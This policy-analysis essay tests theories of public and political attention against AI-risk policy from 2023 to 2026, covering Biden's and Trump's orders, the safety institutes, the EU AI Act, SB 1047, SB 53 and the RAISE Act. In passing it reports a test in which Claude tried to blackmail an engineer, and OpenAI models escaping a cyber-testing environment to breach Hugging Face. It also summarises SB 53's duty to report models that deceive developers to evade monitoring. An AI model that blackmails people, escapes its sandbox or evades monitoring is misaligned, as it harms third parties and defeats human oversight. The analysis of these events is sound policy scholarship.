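Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending the requirement that developers of potentially dangerous models report on their training and safety tests. The order that followed included no similar requirement. It aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) by R Street, a think tank critical of AI regulation. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

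The American institute is harder to classify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a more hopeful view, that the institute's "core mission" would continue under the new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a deeper shift in priorities from long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

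The mission list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) partly supports both readings. The center would still test AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Loss of human control is not on the list, and covert, malicious behavior appears only as a possible flaw in adversaries' systems. These changes are large enough to count the institute as replaced.

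The center then grew weaker. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Most of this decline would not show up in a count of organizations, which would include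 only the two successions.

Britain's change was smaller. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as subjects when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Those subjects concern other AI harms, so if anything the new remit gave AI risk a larger share of the institute's work.

The summits continued, but their purpose changed. The 2024 Seoul summit was still about safety. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the announcements included investments of more than €100 billion, and Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. India hosted the next summit, called the AI Impact Summit, a year later.

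The EU's rules for general-purpose models kept to their original timetable, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In July 2026 the Commission confirmed that it would enforce the duties on the most advanced models, including those on loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

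In June 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The Commission had proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, so the 2023 surge did not produce them. The EU did not delay the part of the law that the surge had strengthened.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing a binding law on AI risk. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, organized a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it on September 29.

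Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), came out a few months before the state adopted a narrower law, SB 53.

The bill illustrates the friction Baumgartner and Jones describe, since it had a majority in both houses but failed because one person, the governor, refused to sign it. It also shows the gap between Kingdon's agenda and decision windows. The proposal was ready and lawmakers considered the problem serious enough to legislate on, but supporters still had to persuade the governor, who was hearing from the state's most important industry.

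### Which cause came first?

A change of government is the obvious explanation for the losses in Washington. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Kraus adds that some Republicans saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy nonprofit in April 2025 of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship".

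However, a change of government doesn't always have this effect. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, it kept the institute they had founded. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before Trump won the election. France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then turned against binding rules for them about 18 months later, in late 2023, under the same president.

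France's reversal suggests an earlier cause, fear of the cost of regulation. The French AI startup Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Such arguments had reached the French, German and Italian governments by that autumn, while the surge was still under way and more than a year before Trump's return.

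In Downs's theory, the public must learn the cost too, but the evidence that it did is poor. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which belief in the net benefits of AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percent in France and Germany and 4 percent in the United States. People who like AI products more may be less willing to give them up, but the polls did not show that people had considered the cost of making AI safe and lost interest.

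Some officials did discover costs after acting, as Peters and Hogwood would expect. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a major AI law in 2024 and by 2025 supported a federal ban on most such state laws. Sweden's prime minister asked to pause the AI Act's introduction. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules is more ambiguous. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that politicians presented the changes as reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness, but she thinks they mostly bought time. The EU needed the time partly because European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would use to comply. None of these measures was mainly about AI risk.

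Competition with China was a popular justification for the retreat but is less convincing as the original cause. R Street contrasts two Senate hearings. At the Judiciary Committee's hearing in May 2023, senators discussed licensing AI systems and creating a new regulator. The Commerce Committee called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman testified at both, asking for regulation at the first and saying at the second that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

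These were different committees under different parties, so the contrast doesn't show that the same senators changed their minds. Talk of a race also predated 2025. American searches for "AI race" had risen after ChatGPT's release, and Cruz had spoken about competition with China in 2016.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model, often blamed for the turn, came too late to cause the first big policy loss, Trump's revocation of Biden's order. The Chinese company released the powerful model in January 2025, and an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". It set off record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia on January 27, a week after the revocation. R1 may have made it easier to defend that decision and to take the next ones. In June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", although their 2023 code of conduct had advised developers to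 test whether models could copy themselves.

Some of the policies and institutions that came out of 2023 were easier to undo than others because of their legal form. A president can revoke an order, and a commerce secretary can rewrite an institute's mission almost as easily, but changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The friction that had slowed the Act's passage then protected it from a change in political mood. The British institute is an exception, because ministers could have closed it without a new law and chose not to.

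### Was the window too small?

Advocates of AI safety policy started arguing about their mistakes before Trump took office. The best-known criticism came from inside the field. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that the policy window ChatGPT had opened was too small for the advocates' ambitions.

The policy window opened before most of the dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates were asking governments to regulate future technology. To justify strict rules, they had to describe frightening scenarios. They usually added qualifications, but busy officials remembered only the scenarios. Some officials came to think that AI would very soon help people create dangerous pathogens. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility. Rules against future dangers also impose paperwork and expense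 immediately, but if they work, nobody sees the disasters they prevented.

Leicht thought that these attempts had also created a lasting opposition. In California, open-source supporters in universities and companies outside the leading developers kept fighting SB 1047 even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. They now knew one another and which arguments worked, so they could organize faster against the next bill. Advocates had also gained allies who made them look partisan or opposed to technology, such as SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which endorsed SB 1047.

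He considered the safety institutes a better investment. Governments had met little resistance in founding them, they had built up expertise, and officials would listen to them when the dangers became more concrete. He wanted advocates to put more of their effort into getting the institutes funded and established in law.

Leicht's forecast that Biden's order and the American institute were in danger proved correct within six months. His claim about opposition is harder to judge, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have fought binding rules whenever advocates proposed them. France's resistance began before SB 1047 existed. Altman may have changed his position in response to the new administration, as R Street suggests, rather than out of resentment of earlier proposals.

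The record since then fits poorly with Leicht's preference for institutions over rules. The EU's binding duties are in force and officials are using them, while the American institute has lost its name, much of its mission and its permanent leadership. Leicht could reply that the institute suffered because of its association with Biden's order, and that Congress never gave it the legal basis he recommended. The British institute's record supports his view, since it survived a change of government and has a much larger budget. These cases suggest that legal protection and support from both parties matter more than whether a measure is a rule or an institution.

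Leicht was more pessimistic in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, a later essay written after the Paris summit. He argued that politicians in 2023 knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025, many thought they understood it, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Polls showed support for safety rules, but voters did not rank them as a priority. Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, but Democrats were not committed enough to defend it. He advised against simply relabeling safety as "security" and against another fight like the one over SB 1047.

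Other advocates drew the opposite lesson, that the movement had pushed too little. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that the field had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, many good proposals were "orphaned" because nobody was presenting them to people who could adopt them. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, about the closure of his organization, gives his estimate that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. These estimates come from one advocate with an obvious interest in more money for advocacy, but if they are even roughly right, most of Congress never heard a detailed proposal during the surge.

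Advocates can propose policies more often without proposing stronger ones. For someone who believes, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, that governments must shut down advanced AI development, SB 1047 would have been inadequate even if Newsom had signed it. Leicht partly conceded this point, writing that advocates should have gone further if 2023 was the only chance to prevent a catastrophe. He also accepted that his case for patience is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first.

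A third group advises advocates to have a plan, with detailed laws, ready for a future crisis. They argue that large coalitions are too slow and small victories too weak, but that an AI disaster, or perhaps mass unemployment, could briefly make governments willing to take drastic steps. The failure of the 2023 pause proposal, which came without such a plan, supports their view. Leicht objects that a useful warning may never come, because AI could go well until the first serious accident, which might itself be the catastrophe.

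These disagreements are partly about which theory is right. Leicht talks about windows, as Kingdon does, but his main argument relies on Baumgartner and Jones's ideas that a push for change provokes pushback and that institutions outlast the enthusiasm that created them. The case for bolder demands also relies on Baumgartner and Jones, because if large changes are rare, advocates waste a burst of attention by using it for small ones. Green-Lowe's case for more advocacy fits Kingdon's view that proposals need entrepreneurs. The crisis planners depend on Kingdon almost completely, since they expect a focusing event and want a proposal ready to attach to it.

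### Did activity settle at a higher level?

Peters and Hogwood found more government activity, on average, after a peak than before it. Governments had no organization devoted to AI risk before 2023, so nobody can calculate the size of the rise in this case. But the direction is the same, since the American and British institutes and the EU's AI Office all still exist in some form three years after the 2023 peak.

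The kinds of change also match what Peters and Hogwood found. Successions became more common after a burst of new organizations in their study, and four of the five products of 2023 survive, two of them in a changed form. But they expected successions mostly where people wanted to build on early work or repair it, and Lutnick changed the American institute because he objected to its purpose. Three years is also short compared with the decades they studied, and the 2025 surge may have helped some of these bodies survive. It can't fully explain their survival, because four of the five had already reached their present state by June 2025.

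Events after the peak let us score the end of the 2023 surge and complete its single score for policy. The evidence on the end is about officials because the available news counts don't track AI risk separately through 2024 and 2025.

| Account | Start | End | Policy | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Multiple streams | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
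| Public arenas | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Real developments | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Kingdon's framework fits best because the largest losses followed a change in who held power, which is one of the reasons he gives for a policy window closing. It therefore keeps the point on policy that it earned in 2023. Its lead is smaller than it looks, because it does not explain why some measures survived hostile politics better than others, whereas Baumgartner and Jones's concept of friction does. Their theory and Downs's also both predicted that new bodies would outlast the peak. Downs expected such bodies to have modest resources, which describes the American institute well.

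Downs gets no point for the end of the surge, because the arguments about cost that preceded it circulated among companies and ministers, and there is no sign that they changed the public's mind. The image of a race with China could fit both punctuated equilibrium and the public arenas model, but it existed throughout the surge, so it can't explain why officials' interest in AI risk fell when it did. The benchmark loses a point because that interest fell while AI was still advancing. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

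## Which account best explains the 2025 surge?

In the United States, the 2025 surge was stronger among politicians and campaigners than among the general public. It also produced the country's first laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California and New York passed these laws while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

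### How far did concern spread?

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) reported the last two. Concern rose in the spring of 2025, but only to its late 2023 level. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was equally precise, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly 6 points, about as large as the rise.

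Searches showed even less alarm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. A forum post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, reported that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5 and dropped back on August 2. Public interest seldom changes so abruptly, so a data fault or automated searches may be responsible.

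AI as a whole was becoming more important to voters, though it started from a low base. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but found that its importance had grown more over the year than that of any other issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused the firm of testing a political ad with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. This accusation is a good reason to distrust the firm's results on what persuades voters, but it has little bearing on the ranking.

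Congress was busy with AI in 2025, though less so than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 131 witnesses at hearings on any AI subject in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Few members had spoken about the most advanced systems. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to search every member's public statements and found about 20 who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Going by its descriptions, about a third of those members showed little concern about catastrophe, and most of that third worried about losing a race to China. The method is rough, but the results don't suggest that Congress was alarmed about AI risk. The debate about extinction from AI reached a wider audience in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

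### From a scenario to a Senate vote

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes it as a 71-page scenario, extrapolated from current trends, in which AI changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

In June a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on why American AI "must lead". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, testified that there were two races. One was with China, for commercial and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he thought countries could only survive that race, not win it. He recommended deregulation for the first race and possibly a treaty for the second.

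Several members asked about the second race. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could endanger everyone. Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, welcomed these exchanges but noted that most of the hearing was about beating China. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, compared the mood with that of spring 2023 and judged it more likely to last, but admitted this might be wishful thinking.

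Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as part of a large budget bill that the House had passed by one vote. By late June the Senate had reduced the moratorium to a financial penalty, and states that regulated AI would probably lose their share of a $500 million fund. Technology companies lobbied for the provision, and a group funded by Meta spent at least $1 million on advertising. Republican senators including Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul wanted the provision removed.

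On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a few days earlier Transformer could name only six dissatisfied Republican senators and two who were unsure. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once it was clear the moratorium would fail. This rush to the winning side fits Baumgartner and Jones's account.

The most drastic demands came in the autumn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it, but no government adopted the ban.

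Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and later that month Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Did a change of venue make the difference?

Punctuated equilibrium would explain the state laws as a change of venue, from Congress to state legislatures, which have clear authority and less gridlock. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 1,208 state AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024.

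Trump's hostility to AI regulation can't be why advocates first turned to the states, because California's legislature passed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force. Congress's failure to pass anything after 2023 is a more likely reason.

The moratorium fits the theory better because the dispute was about which venue should decide. Companies that faced rules in many states wanted to move the decision to Washington, where the politics favored them. When the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House tried weaker measures. According to Stanford HAI, the December order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and attached conditions to some federal funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway.

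California's law also seems to have influenced New York's. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cites legal analyses of amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53 before the RAISE Act took effect. Baumgartner and Jones would expect such copying, though Parinandi and colleagues found no sign of it among states before 2023.

The theory does not explain why the same governor rejected one bill and signed another a year later, since the venue was the same both times.

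### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53?

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million to train | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm | Write, publish and follow a safety plan |
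| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine | For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for managing them well. A company with a weak plan complies if it publishes the plan, follows it and describes it honestly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the approach as "very light-touch", and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version.

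Even so, the law is clearly about AI risk. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the causes it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and significantly increases the danger.

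How one bill led to the other is well documented. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cites the June 2025 report by Newsom's expert group as a reason for acting. The state Senate had already passed SB 53 on May 28, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing center, and legislators added the safety duties over the summer.

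Legislators then weakened them to reduce opposition. They dropped audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also let companies keep risk assessments private for models used only internally, provided they sent summaries to the state. Anthropic, labor groups, and AI safety groups supported the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

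Kingdon's framework explains this sequence well. Specialists had years to refine the proposal, and the final version met his tests of feasibility and tolerable cost. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue doing so. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone, a policy adviser at a British think tank, similarly advised advocates to write regulations that were not yet politically possible and keep them ready for the next rise in interest.

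The case does not fit Kingdon's account well in one respect, because he did not think a better proposal could open a window. California had the same governor, and his party still controlled the legislature, so the most obvious change was in the proposal. The later version of the framework, which separates agenda windows from decision windows, explains this more easily. The subject had been on California's agenda since 2024, and concessions secured the decision.

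Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it might miss dangerous smaller models, doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. The new law has the same limitation and adds a revenue test, although state officials must recommend updates to the definitions every year. The lighter burden on companies better explains why he signed it.

### Did jobs and children widen the coalition?

Hilgartner and Bosk would look for new definitions of the problem. In 2025 more people came to see AI as a threat to jobs and children, which gave unions, parents and religious conservatives reasons to want regulation. Blackburn, for example, objected that the moratorium could let technology companies exploit children and artists.

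In October, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes tested, jobs did best overall, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The test ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they wanted to know how to mobilize people.

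Worry about jobs grew during this period. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Workers seemed less worried about their own industries. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected fewer jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. The evidence on data centers is weaker. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) connects AI with electricity costs and pollution, but it dates from March 2026 and the firm produced it with a climate coalition.

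The wider coalition helped defeat the moratorium, which would have threatened state AI laws of every kind, but it did less for laws on AI risk. Of the 144 state AI laws in 2025, 67 restricted deepfakes, and only two prominent ones dealt with frontier models. The coalition had formed around protecting children, and it passed laws on that subject. California and New York, both controlled by Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 more states, eight of them controlled by Republicans, then passed similar laws.

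Trump's order shows the same limit. It left states free to legislate on child safety and data centers but made no such exception for frontier models. Campaigners who use concerns about jobs or children to build support for rules on AI risk may therefore get rules on those issues instead. Whittlestone recommended looking for policies that serve several goals but warned against introducing safety measures under false pretenses.

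Attention also rose and fell at different times in different arenas. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined company annual reports and found that the share mentioning any kind of risk from AI tripled to 30.4 percent in 2024, when officials' interest in AI risk was falling, and reached 41.2 percent in 2025. Most of these risks are probably commercial or legal, so the figures are a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. But they fit Hilgartner and Bosk's view that a problem can be at several stages at once.

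### A second rise within two years

The public's response in 2025 looks like the weaker revival of interest that Downs expected in the post-problem stage. Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, then partly recovered. The number of witnesses in Congress also stayed below its 2023 level. A defender of Downs could add that parts of the issue became attached to more prominent problems, as he predicted. But the chatbot stories of late August came too late to explain the rise in concern, which had happened by June.

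This explanation is still weak on the cause of the decline, since there is no sign that the public had learned what safety would cost. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest instead that people avoid reminders of their own death, which resembles Downs's remark that some people suppress thoughts of a threatening problem. They acknowledge an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced the public. They argue that the film had this effect because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but their message test could show only that warnings of extinction persuaded fewer people, not why.

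### Old arguments and corporate power

Some critics saw nothing new behind the surge. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traced both *AI 2027* and the Yudkowsky and Soares book to arguments made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and by Nick Bostrom in 2014. In this chain of reasoning, AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then pursues goals that are fatal to people. He argued that by November 2025 nobody had observed the self-sustaining improvement the first step requires.

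An argument's age is not evidence against it. *AI 2027* was a forecast about later years, so the absence of runaway self-improvement in 2025 could not refute it. El Louadi's objection is stronger against the book's near-certainty, because each step in the chain could fail. Unlike the older works, the scenario also included a dated sequence of events that readers could check against what happened.

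He also repeated the charge that talk of extinction distracts from the power of a few companies, citing Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. The state laws of 2025 are evidence against a simple version of this charge, since legislatures dealt far more often with deepfakes than with catastrophe. SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest companies, but it lets them write their own safety plans. Stanford HAI found that industry supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018. Critics of corporate power can reasonably say that neither the deepfake laws nor SB 53 reduced the companies' influence over the rules.

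### Scoring the accounts

The scores cover the start of the surge and the policies of 2025. The column for the start also fills in the missing score for how AI risk returned after the 2023 surge.

| Account | Start | Policy in 2025 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Multiple streams | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Public arenas | +1 | 0 | +1 |
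| Real developments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Downs's model gets its first point for explaining how a surge started, because the revival was partial. Hilgartner and Bosk's model also gets a point, because the surge began when advocates presented an old danger in new forms. The blackmail test was a few weeks old when Dunn asked about it, and it gave members of Congress something more concrete to discuss than Good's argument. Kingdon's framework gets 0 because the political change that preceded the surge was hostile to AI safety, although the blackmail test could be called a focusing event.

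The real-developments account scores 0 on explaining the start of the surge because the evidence is mixed. AI had advanced greatly before attention rose, but far more capable systems caused no more public concern than the systems of 2023 had. On policy, California adopted its first rules as the technology improved, but they were weaker than the ones Governor Newsom had rejected a year earlier.

Punctuated equilibrium explains how frontier laws could pass despite White House opposition, because policy could be made in several venues, while Kingdon's multiple streams theory attributes Newsom's signing of SB 53 to the revised proposal. Kingdon's explanation is better supported, because SB 53 cites the report that shaped it. Baumgartner and Jones, who developed punctuated equilibrium, would also expect a new venue to weaken the companies' control over safety decisions, but SB 53 left most of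 those decisions with the companies.

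## What happened to attention and policy after the 2025 surge?

Attention to AI risk rose again in 2026, and this time those warning about it could point to AI systems that had escaped from a test. Senators tried to write a law in September but gave up within three weeks, while California passed two laws.

In December 2025, an analyst could have derived a different prediction for 2026 from each theory. Nobody seems to have published these predictions at the time, so the versions below may have benefited from hindsight.

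| Account | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Concern about AI risk stays below its 2023 peak, and people meet the subject mainly through jobs, children or electricity bills. Costly federal rules stall. |
| Punctuated equilibrium | States keep adding rules because Congress is blocked. Federal policy barely changes unless news coverage, public concern and hearings rise together. |
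| Multiple streams | Congress passes no law on AI risk under a hostile president, even after a frightening event. States with proposals ready can act, and the November elections may open the next federal window. |
| Public arenas | The warnings of 2025 wear out, and an election takes up space. Attention rises only if someone offers new evidence or an unexpected person gives the warning. |
| Real developments | Attention rises after a major advance or incident, and rules then tighten. |

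### An escape, a letter and a resignation

The year's first big restriction came before most of the alarm. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the supply of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government was now licensing models in practice, though the order said it wasn't.

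The withdrawal fits two of the theories poorly. Downs would not expect officials to impose such a costly restriction before the public was alarmed. Baumgartner and Jones would expect new institutions to get involved first, but the Commerce Department already worked on AI and used an existing power. Neither problem is serious, because the restriction lasted less than three weeks and export controls are a national security tool with no clear link to AI risk.

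In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a security breach. OpenAI said on July 21 that its unreleased models had caused it (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026)). OpenAI had been testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, and they left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026)). The breach was far from a catastrophe, but people could see it as an example of the danger, as Americans had seen the 1988 drought as an example of global warming.

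A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing the next generation of AI systems.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of data, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward self-improving superintelligence. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views within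 a day and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reported that some experts at the laboratories privately put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 10 percent or more.

Other current and former employees of the two companies then spoke out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but now they were asking for limits on their own business.

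### Did attention follow the incident or the warning?

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence so far for the simpler view that attention follows real developments. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that incidents of AI agents breaking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and planned a subcommittee investigation.

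The timing fits less well, because Congress did not rush to act until Coxon resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people close to the Senate talks who said that his resignation was the main motive for the bill. Congress is usually away in August, which explains part of the delay. But if the breach had been enough to prompt Congress to act, the resignation should have made little difference.

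Hilgartner and Bosk's model can explain that difference. Coxon was an unexpected person to give the warning because he had helped build the systems he feared, and his story was dramatic and easy to tell. However, people had left AI companies with similar warnings before without senators starting to draft a law within days. The breach probably made his claim easier to believe. On this reading, explaining the difference requires both the evidence from the breach and the drama of the resignation.

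### Three weeks in the Senate

Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Among the negotiators, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had the most say over what reached the Senate floor, and Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would have to consider the bill first. Another negotiator, Amy Klobuchar, could help find the Democratic votes the bill would need, because most legislation takes 60 votes in the Senate.

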